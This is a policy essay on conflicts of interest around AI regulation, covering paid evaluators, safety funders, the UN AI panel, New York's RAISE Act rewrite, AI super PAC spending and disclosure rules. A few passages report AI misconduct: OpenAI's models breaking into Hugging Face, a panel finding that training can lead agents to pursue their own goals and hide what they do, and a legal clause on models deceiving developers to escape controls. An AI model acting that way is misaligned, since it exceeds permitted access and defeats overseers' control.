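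Some organisations that argue for independent evaluation of AI also sell it. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, from the evaluation company Forum AI, argues that AI companies "can't grade their own homework". FAR.AI, which could do such work, signed the September letter that asked senators to make independent audits compulsory. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* credits evaluators with helping to get AI regulations passed. The argument for independent evaluation may well be right, since a company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest. But it is more persuasive from groups that would not get the contracts, such as Consumer Reports, which signed the same letter.

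An evaluator gains if the law requires more testing, so its testimony to legislators may exaggerate the need for tests. Its income could also bias it in the other direction. A developer may be more likely to rehire an evaluator that writes mild reports, so those reports may understate the danger. If an evaluator with an income of $12 million did all three of one developer's yearly evaluations for $2 million each, half of its income would come from a company it has to be willing to criticise.

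The Massachusetts text deals with part of this problem. Besides its rules on independence and payment, it would let a developer divide the work between several evaluators, making each less dependent on it. The attorney general would have to support new evaluation groups and, if legislators provided the money, arrange government or pooled funding. Developers could pay until that funding existed. The attorney general could publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on how well they found problems. But the ratings could also take account of feedback from developers, who might mark down a strict evaluator.

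Ratings matter because buyers can't easily judge the quality of a safety test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A model may pass because the test was too easy, and it may be years before anyone finds out. A developer that only wants to comply with the law can therefore buy the cheapest test that qualifies.

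The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress includes government evaluators, who might take work away from private ones. A private evaluation group's position on the bill is therefore a way to check its motives, since a group that supported it would be acting against its commercial interest.

### Who funds the safety groups?

Several of the largest donors to AI safety work have also owned parts of AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in it too. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the AI safety field.

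Both donors were concerned about AI before they held shares in Anthropic. Tallinn helped to start the institute in 2014, and Open Philanthropy was making grants for AI safety several years before Anthropic existed. They therefore probably invested in Anthropic because they worried about AI, rather than the other way round. The shares could still affect which safety policies they fund now.

AI safety research may receive much more money. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion, based on reported rather than disclosed shareholdings. The pledge names no recipients, but the article points out that the founders built their careers among the effective altruists who fund AI safety research.

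A charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic's founders has an indirect stake in the company's share price. If the founders gave shares worth $37.8 billion and a new law then cut the price by 10 per cent, charities would have $3.8 billion less to spend. They would lose nothing from a law that hurt only OpenAI. If the prospect of donations influences safety groups, they would probably support audits, which Anthropic wants, say less about a halt to training, which would hurt it, and criticise OpenAI more readily than Anthropic for similar mistakes.

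The September letter from the twenty organisations is mixed evidence on this. It accuses "leading AI companies" of breaking the public's trust, without exempting Anthropic, and calls for binding government standards, but it doesn't call for a halt to training. The signers may have wanted to avoid offending donors, or they may have judged that the Senate wouldn't accept a halt. They also included general consumer and democracy groups that may never have wanted one.

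Some safety groups have asked for stricter rules than those Anthropic endorsed. Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in 2025. Two months after the bill became law, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the law's transparency rules "insufficient". ARI later published the September letter. Anthropic has since supported stricter state laws, so the disagreement may have been about timing.

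Governments also fund AI safety work, which can create conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned about AI since 2023, sits on the expert advisory board of the British government's Alignment Project. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes the project's grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded. The government said the board has no role in choosing grants, but when asked in the House of Lords what interests board members had declared, it didn't say. Bengio's warnings came before the grant, so the grant doesn't explain them, but it's reasonable to ask whether he helped shape the programme that funded his organisation.

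### The UN panel and its donors

Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. On 21 September 2026 the panel published an assessment of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The panel found that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of AI agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do (UN Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

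Four days later the British news site Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It had earlier presented the 40 members as serving "in their personal capacity independent of any government", in the words of CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Kahl reports that the UN had also assessed members' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed safeguards where necessary, such as standing aside from a decision.

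Outsiders need details to judge how serious an acknowledged conflict of interest is, although the conflict alone does not prove bias. In July the UN Scientific Panel on AI named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel did not publish the amounts, the conditions or its members' declarations of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, called this "not evidence of capture" but wanted each member's interests made public. They also complained that the panel's first report gave much more space to catastrophic risk than to the harm AI already does, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some prominent members.

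The allegation about the donors' ties doesn't, on its own, show whether the panel was likely to be too harsh or too lenient. An investor in OpenAI would presumably want a mild verdict on the Hugging Face attack, which the panel did not give. A donor who funds AI safety research might welcome an alarming verdict, even if it embarrassed a company in which the donor had shares.

Byline Times had made a similar argument in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which looked at the backgrounds of people on a British government taskforce and warned that private interests might unduly influence it. People's backgrounds can show where to look for bias, but not whether anyone acted on it. The critics have ties too. Tech Policy Press, which published the article by Tucker and colleagues, has taken money from the Omidyar Network, and Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended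 creating the panel. The article disclosed both ties.

### Does Anthropic want rules that burden its rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of hurting startups through "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve a company instead of the public. Dario Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted small firms.

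Amodei's point about exemptions is largely right, since the state laws' main duties start at $500 million in revenue. If compliance cost every large developer $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.02 per cent for one that earned $50 billion. The rules would therefore cost a fast-growing challenger the largest share of its revenue, but few companies would abandon a $500 million business to save 2 per cent of revenue. Anthropic's biggest rivals, OpenAI and Google, could pay as easily as Anthropic.

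A better version of the charge is that Anthropic wants its large rivals to bear costs it already bears. If it spends more than they do on testing, a law requiring everyone to test would remove their cost advantage. Published evaluations would also help Anthropic win cautious business customers if it did better in them than OpenAI. Gizmodo, which sided with Anthropic over the liability shield, thought some of the company's support for safety was marketing. Such commercial motives would make Anthropic a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, though the public would still benefit if the tests worked.

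The rules would also expose Anthropic to risks. In Massachusetts, outsiders would get access to its most capable models and could publicly contradict its account of their dangers. An unfavourable report could cost it far more than the evaluator's fee, particularly now that it has public shareholders.

Anthropic has sometimes worked to make bills weaker. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove parts of SB 1047, including a new state agency and penalties that could apply before any harm had happened. It gave the bill cautious support only after they made many of the changes. A company that expected the law to bind it would have had more reason to ask for these changes than one that mainly wanted to burden others. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 after legislators had removed that bill's audit requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell,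 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability shield is the best evidence against the charge, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. But it isn't conclusive. If Anthropic thought its own models were less likely than OpenAI's to cause a disaster, it may have expected the shield to help OpenAI more.

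Anthropic seems to want rules that it can accept and that its main competitors would dislike more. The record is much less consistent with a plan to keep startups out. California's Assure Act could test this better, because Washenko reports that it would extend the state's rules to more companies. If Anthropic lobbied for the rules to cover small developers who pose little danger, Sacks's accusation would look much stronger.

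### People who act against their income

The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It supports AI regulation and started in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. Its main opponent has more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though some OpenAI staff have given money to groups that favour regulation.

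Such gifts are good evidence of what the donors believe, but they cost less than they seem to. Suppose an OpenAI employee owns $2 million of the company's shares, and a strict law would cut their value by 5 per cent. The employee would lose $100,000 if the law passed, but a $5,000 donation hardly changes the chance that it will pass, so the donation costs about $5,000. This is Olson's argument in reverse, because one person's gift makes so little difference that employees can follow their consciences at little cost to themselves.

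Some of the people behind the Guardrails Alliance may also have a financial reason to support regulation. Unions may hope it will protect their members' jobs, and a technology worker may fear being replaced by AI more than a fall in a rival company's shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger personal risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only later that it would not take such shares away. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that relies on donors, and he signed the September letter to the Senate. His income may now depend on people worrying about AI, but he had already shown that he would give up the shares to speak freely about it.

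## Have these coalitions changed laws and elections?

It is hard to show that a lobbying campaign weakened a bill, because the bill might have got weaker anyway. Sponsors often ask for more than they expect to keep, governors have views of their own, and legislators sometimes drop a clause because it was badly drafted. An ally's influence is even harder to show when the AI companies it depends on were lobbying for the same thing.

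Startup groups' success rate can overstate their influence. Suppose AI providers lobby against 20 bills, and startup groups join them on ten. Seven of those ten bills get weaker, and so do six of the other ten. The startup groups have a success rate of 70 per cent, but if the two sets of bills were otherwise alike, they made a difference to about one of the ten bills they opposed. In practice the two sets would probably differ, because allies tend to join the fights that matter most.

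### What would count as evidence?

With only a few AI safety laws to compare, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence.

- Matching text. If an amendment grants a detailed request that only one group made, that group probably influenced it. The match means much less if legislators could have found the same words elsewhere.
- Officials' statements. These are most useful when they embarrass the speaker. A governor will rarely admit to giving in to donors, and a sponsor who accepted a weak compromise has a reason to exaggerate the pressure.
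- Timing. A change soon after a campaign is suggestive, but groups also start campaigns because they know a decision is near.
- Similar bills. If a bill kept its strict clauses in a state where allies stayed quiet, their campaign elsewhere may have mattered. But states copy each other's laws, so the cases are not independent.

Changes that an ally opposed, or never asked for, count against its influence.

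### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In early December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. After negotiations, Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December and the agreed rewrite on 27 March 2026. The rewritten law takes effect in January 2027.

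The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) is the text that passed in June, and *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) is its rewrite. Hochul did not publish her first proposal, but people who had seen it described it to Dayen of The American Prospect and to Lapowsky, who wrote about it for Transformer.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's first proposal | Agreed in December 2025 |
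|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if someone might die | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable only after harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
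| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same as in the governor's proposal |

The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under the June text, if thieves stole a company's model, the company would usually have had to warn the state before anyone used it. Under the rewrite, the company can wait until someone is hurt. The rewrite still requires an early report in one case, when a model deceives its developer to escape controls and so makes a catastrophe more likely.

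Legislators did win some concessions, including the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, and a new rule-making office that large developers must help fund. The rewrite also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, though some summaries of the law still give the old figure.

### Who asked for the changes?

The bill's opponents had some success before the legislature voted. An earlier draft in the New York State Senate required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and voided any contract in which a developer shifted its liability onto its customers. None of this was in the bill that passed. (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts the audits and whistleblower rules among the things the governor's rewrite removed, but they had already gone.)

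Trade associations opposed the audit and liability rules in New York's RAISE Act on 12 May, in R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). On 29 May a group of investors asked legislators to reconsider both, according to Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). The bill that passed in June didn't require audits, and it narrowed the test for holding a developer responsible. Under the earlier draft, a developer was responsible if its work made it "substantially easier or more likely" for someone else to cause harm. The new test required the work to be a "substantial factor" in harm that the developer could have foreseen and prevented.

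This is the closest match between a change in the law and a request from allies that earn money from AI companies. But the trade associations had made the same request 17 days earlier, so the investors' request may have made no difference.

One of the changes went against startups' interests by removing the rule that stopped developers from passing their liability on to customers. The small software firm in the earlier example would have wanted that rule. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, objected to it. Engine, which advocates for startups, had signed the 12 May letter against the bill, but that letter contained no request to keep the rule.

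After the vote, opponents appealed to the governor. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), written for the trade association NetChoice, argued that "unreasonable risk" was too vague and that developers would be liable for other people's crimes. The second complaint was exaggerated, because the bill gave victims no new right to sue. Hochul's rewrite removed the limit on releases, but she did not veto the bill. The law still requires developers to publish information about risks, a requirement that NetChoice considers a violation of free speech.

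Other allies had mixed results:

- The startup network backed by Andreessen Horowitz objected to the $100 million threshold and to the coverage of smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, in American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*. The rewrite dropped both.
- The AI Alliance had complained that the number of operations used in training was an arbitrary measure of risk. The rewrite made that number the only test of whether a model is a frontier model, the opposite of what the Alliance wanted.
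- None of the letters came from a university. The June bill exempted academic research at any accredited university. The rewrite limited the exemption to universities in New York and added Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

The American Innovators Network's apparent success is weak evidence of influence, because California's law contained neither of the provisions the network objected to. Once Hochul had decided to copy that law, most of the differences between it and New York's bill would have disappeared whether or not anyone had complained about them. Her reasons for choosing California's text therefore matter more.

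### Why did Hochul copy California?

Hochul wrote in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. These reasons are plausible because large developers already had to comply with SB 53, and its text was ready to use.

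AI companies and startups had been urging New York to follow SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, said publicly that matching laws would create a national standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). But Hochul may not have been simply carrying out the association's wishes. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording and that Hochul's draft went further than the association had asked.

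The industry may also have influenced New York's law indirectly, through California's. San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that the provisions New York imported were about 95 per cent the same as California's. They included the rule that a stolen model counts as an incident only if someone is hurt, which California's legislators had added in the last weeks before passing SB 53. New York officials could have copied that rule without knowing who had wanted it.

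Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who had signed the letter of 29 May, also held fundraisers for her. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions". One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed, as a "gut reaction", that a super PAC had frightened Hochul, because it began advertising against Bores in the week she proposed the rewrite.

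Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that he had "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". The American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract covered recruiting people to "champion responsible AI", an example of the subsidised participation described earlier. Google showed the network's advertisements more than 6 million times. But 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported the bill, and its supporters included startups and venture capital firms. Hochul still changed the bill, so letters from small companies and experts did not decide the outcome.

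There is good evidence that the technology industry got most of what it wanted on releases and penalties, and moderate evidence that investors added to the pressure. There is little sign that startups, universities or open-source groups changed the law by themselves. The final text also leaves out the whistleblower protections in California's law, although neither the trade associations' letter of 12 May nor the investors' letter mentioned whistleblowers. Somebody may have asked for that omission privately.

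### The fight over preemption

In 2025 supporters of a single national policy tried to stop states from regulating AI through a ten-year moratorium in Congress's budget bill. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so a committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a right-wing Republican, said she would not vote for "the rise of the machines", and Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democrat, also opposed it. About 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it, as did Encode, Common Sense Media and other advocacy groups. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote a newspaper article against it, and the White House was reportedly annoyed with his company. A poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's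 *AI Safety Newsletter #57* (2025) found that 50 per cent of Republican voters opposed the moratorium and 30 per cent supported it.

The White House, Senator Ted Cruz and the American Innovators Network supported the moratorium, and the network asked senators to back a pause. The moratorium then lost by 99 votes to 1, a margin too wide to credit its defeat to any single group. The state legislators also had their own reason to oppose it, because it would have taken away some of their power.

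Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 but failed to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override those laws, but Cooley noted that they would stay in force until Congress or the courts acted.

The later proposals, in June and September 2026, asked for less or offered more in return, and by December the main bills in Congress no longer included an override of state law. After 18 months, the campaign had not produced a federal statute that overrode any state's frontier AI law.

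Technology companies got a partial substitute for a national standard when New York copied California's law. San Francisco Public Press overstated this by calling it "almost as good" as a national standard, because Illinois added compulsory audits a few months later and the Massachusetts Senate then voted for even stricter rules.

Allies that depend on AI companies for income did not decide this fight. Startup groups backed the losing side, and most of the organisations that beat it had no obvious income from AI companies. AI providers were also divided, with at least one large company on each side.

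### Who paid for the election campaigns?

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre campaigns for limits on political money, but the largest gifts to super PACs are on the public record.

| Network | Main donors | Reported funding | What it wants |
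|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $125 million | Light regulation and one national law |
| Public First | Anthropic; Dario Amodei | $40 million from Anthropic and $1 million from Amodei | Stronger safeguards |
| Two super PACs funded by Meta | Meta | $65 million | Mostly the election of pro-technology candidates in California |
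| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, unions and parents | About $5 million at its launch | More regulation |

The figures for the first two networks come mainly from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat. Each network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

Anthropic's money went to Public First Action, a non-profit that funds the network's super PACs and doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave some of the money on condition that the group not spend that part on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the news site The Intercept. Such a condition has a limited effect if the group has other money. For example, if Public First Action had already set aside $10 million for research and advertising, a restricted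 gift could cover those costs and free the $10 million for candidates.

Almost none of this money came from the startups, universities and publishers that depend on AI companies. Investors are the exception. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders provided a large share of Leading the Future's budget, and San Francisco Public Press names Conway as another backer. Olson's theory predicts this pattern. Smaller dependent organisations may be among Public First Action's undisclosed donors, but they are unlikely to account for much of the total.

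Dependent businesses might instead have brought in votes by persuading their staff and customers, but no election study has tested this. The networks' advertising suggests that they didn't expect AI to win votes. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Both networks praised Trump to some voters and attacked him to others. A candidate who wins after such a campaign has no mandate on AI policy from the voters who saw it.

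### What did the money achieve?

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was a candidate. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million across all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores.

Bores lost, but this isn't good evidence that Leading the Future's money worked. The group spent about $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if Leading the Future helped to defeat a sponsor of the RAISE Act, it did not get an opponent of regulation in his place.

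Spending fell sharply after the primaries. By late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, though this may have had more to do with Republicans doing badly overall than with AI.

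Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own record was little better, because it lost the most expensive primary and backed some of the losing Republicans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His statement is more persuasive than Public First's because OpenAI's president was one of the biggest donors.

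Super PACs can make their record look good by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI networks copied, claimed success in 86 of its 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million was spent supporting candidates who lost.

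White's *Election results* covers the primaries for 88 seats where crypto or AI super PACs spent money. The PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 per cent, but 28 per cent of the money went to the losing side. The networks lost more often where they spent heavily. Even the competitive races don't show what effect the money had, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it.

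The super PACs' main purpose may be to deter legislators rather than to win elections. A super PAC can influence legislators who fear that it will spend millions against them, even if it never does. The attack on Bores could discourage others from sponsoring safety bills, whatever decided his primary. If it did, there should be fewer or weaker bills. Members of Congress were still proposing strict ones in December 2026, including a licensing regime. This suggests that fear of the super PACs was limited, although there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce.

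### Where public opinion limited the money

AI companies' spending seems to have had the least effect where voters were paying attention. Stan reports that on the day Graham lost in South Carolina, voters elsewhere rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This opposition would explain why the super PACs moved to safe seats and left AI out of their advertisements.

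People who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily support audits or limits on releases, but polls have found support for safety laws too. In New York, 84 per cent backed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer. Hochul weakened it anyway in mostly private negotiations, and could still tell voters that she had signed a strong AI law. On the day she signed it, she wrote that "New York is setting the national standard," according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Few voters would have noticed that a company no longer had to report a stolen model until somebody got hurt, whereas a veto would have been easy for the public to understand and resent.

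## What would disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules achieve?

The officials who read charities' letters supporting AT&T's merger often didn't know that AT&T funded the charities. With a disclosure rule, they could have known. Legislators have some reason to want this information, because studies of corporate grants find that charities are more likely to comment on the same rules as a company just after it gives them money. But US and European records show who lobbies much better than they show who pays, and experiments have had mixed results on how well people use such information.

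### What the public records show

US lobbying records name whoever hires a lobbyist. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It has to name another organisation that funds the lobbying only if that funder gives more than $5,000 in the quarter and helps to plan or direct the work. Donating or paying dues alone doesn't count as helping. A trade association's lawyer complained in Roll Call's *Organizations Struggle With New Disclosure Rules for Members* (2008) that the test of who "actively participates" was too vague to apply. Manufacturers challenged the rule in court, but an appeals court upheld it in 2009.

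The federal lobbying law doesn't cover campaigns that urge the public to write to Congress. California and some other states do regulate them, according to *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*, a law firm's guide.

A US charity's tax return is public and lists the larger grants it makes, but its donors' names are usually not public. A gift from a company's foundation therefore appears in the foundation's return, while a gift straight from the company does not appear in any public record. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Policy Philanthropy and Its Key Role in Civil Society* explains that super PACs must name their donors, but that if a donor is a non-profit, the filing needn't show who funded the non-profit. Giving through a newly formed company can conceal the source in the same way.

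People who comment on a draft federal rule don't have to say who funds them. Witnesses before House committees must declare certain payments from the US and foreign governments, but not payments from companies.

An organisation has to join the European Union's Transparency Register before it can meet a European commissioner. Companies on the register report roughly what they spend on lobbying the EU. Non-profits name any donor that gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of their budget, so a large non-profit does not have to name a company that provides 9 per cent of its budget.

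### Following one payment

In a hypothetical example, an AI company that opposes a bill in Congress gives $500,000 to a national charity that promotes technology in schools. The charity passes $50,000 to a job-training centre in an undecided legislator's district, and the centre's director writes to the legislator to oppose the bill. The charity also pays for some lobbying and advertising of its own.

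| Step | What the public can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the charity $500,000 | The charity's total donations for the year | The company's name |
| The charity gives the centre $50,000 | The grant, in a return that may come out ten months after the year ends | That the money came from the company |
| The charity pays a lobbying firm $30,000 | The charity's name, as the client | The company's name, unless it gave over $5,000 that quarter for the lobbying and helped to direct it |
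| The charity buys advertisements that ask voters to write to Congress | The advertisements | What they cost and who paid |
| The director writes to the legislator | The letter, if the legislator releases it | The grant, unless the director mentions it |

The company's name is no longer visible once its money goes to the charity. If the company had used its own foundation, a researcher could have traced the money, but probably only after the vote. A donor who wanted the bill to pass could use the same route. In Europe, a registered centre would have to name the charity, but not the company, if the grant exceeded a tenth of the centre's budget.

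### Does disclosure change what people do?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Their volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Better-informed advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When the guessers knew this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure left the guessers with less money and the advisers with more.

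*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) offers two explanations for why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel that once they have warned someone they no longer have to be fair. In a later experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice games, and some would win a prize only if the person they advised chose the worse game. Of the people advised to choose the worse game, 52 per cent did so when they didn't know about the adviser's prize, and 81 per cent did so when the adviser told them about it. Those who were told trusted the advice less, but felt that rejecting it would imply the adviser was corrupt.

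That awkwardness should matter less in a legislature. The effect shrank when people learned of the conflict from someone else, chose in private or had time to think, and legislators often read testimony alone, days before a vote. A committee clerk could also report a witness's funding, so that the witness doesn't have to disclose it in person.

Disclosure works better when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between a payment for accurate advice and a larger one for misleading the other person. Without disclosure, 63 per cent chose the larger payment, compared with 33 per cent when they knew they would have to reveal their choice. With disclosure, the share who gave extremely biased advice fell from 27 to 8 per cent.

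A charity can refuse a grant, so its position is closer to this experiment than to the coin jar. But the advisers gave up only a few dollars, and a charity might be giving up a year's rent. It might instead take the grant and stop commenting on AI bills. In that case, disclosure would remove a possibly biased letter without producing an unbiased one.

Experiments on how audiences respond to disclosure have also had mixed results. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) found that hospital clinicians rated a fictional drug study 31 per cent less credible when it came with several conflicts of interest. But Lab Manager's *Study* describes an experiment in which most peer reviewers didn't change their assessments of research after learning of its authors' conflicts. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate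 Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the encouraging laboratory results often come from setups where the adviser is obviously lying on purpose. Legislators would find it much harder to know how far to discount the views of a founder who sincerely agrees with an investor. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) concludes that policy should aim to resolve conflicts of interest and not only reveal them.

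### Naming the funders of witnesses and coalitions

A workable rule would require any organisation that testifies or writes to a committee about a bill to name each funder that had given it more than, say, $10,000 or 5 per cent of its income in the past two years and that stood to gain or lose money from the bill. Funders that pass money on would have to tell recipients where it came from. Otherwise, a job-training centre that received an AI company's money through a charity could truthfully name only the charity, and legislators would not learn that the money came from the company.

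Disclosure rules would require the American Innovators Network to name Andreessen Horowitz as a funder, and private evaluators to name the developers that hire them. The rules would be harder to design for safety groups. Redwood Research, which supported SB 1047 and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A rule that covered only direct funders would not reveal that Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has invested in Anthropic.

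News organisations could follow the same rule. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that funders worried about AI risk have paid for AI coverage at leading newsrooms. Readers have as much reason to know about those grants as about a licensing deal with OpenAI.

Coalitions need a further rule, because their members may not know who is funding them. In early 2026 the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to support the Californian measure on children and AI that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had agreed on. OpenAI provided all the coalition's money, but the coalition's messages to these groups did not mention the company, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation. One non-profit leader said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling". At least two groups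 withdrew, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*.

Common Sense Media (2026) had announced OpenAI's support for the measure in January, and the funding was partly disclosed. Mysterium VPN's blog, which retells the investigation, mentions a flyer that named the funder in fine print, as the law required, though the notice later disappeared. The groups needed the name in the email that asked for their support. The measure concerned children rather than frontier models, but a coalition for or against an audit law could recruit in the same way.

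Coalitions should also say which members approved a position. Under such a rule, the AI Alliance would have had to say whether any university had agreed to its campaign against the RAISE Act. The rule would also show whether the members of a safety coalition had approved a letter or only joined a mailing list.

### Separating researchers from their funders

A university's policy on gifts from AI companies has to cover individual laboratories, where a grant can pay for most of the work. The university could count computing credits as gifts at their market price, publish the contracts and forbid donors to block or delay a paper. It could also require professors to disclose the support when they testify. The same rules should apply to a centre that takes money from a donor who fears AI.

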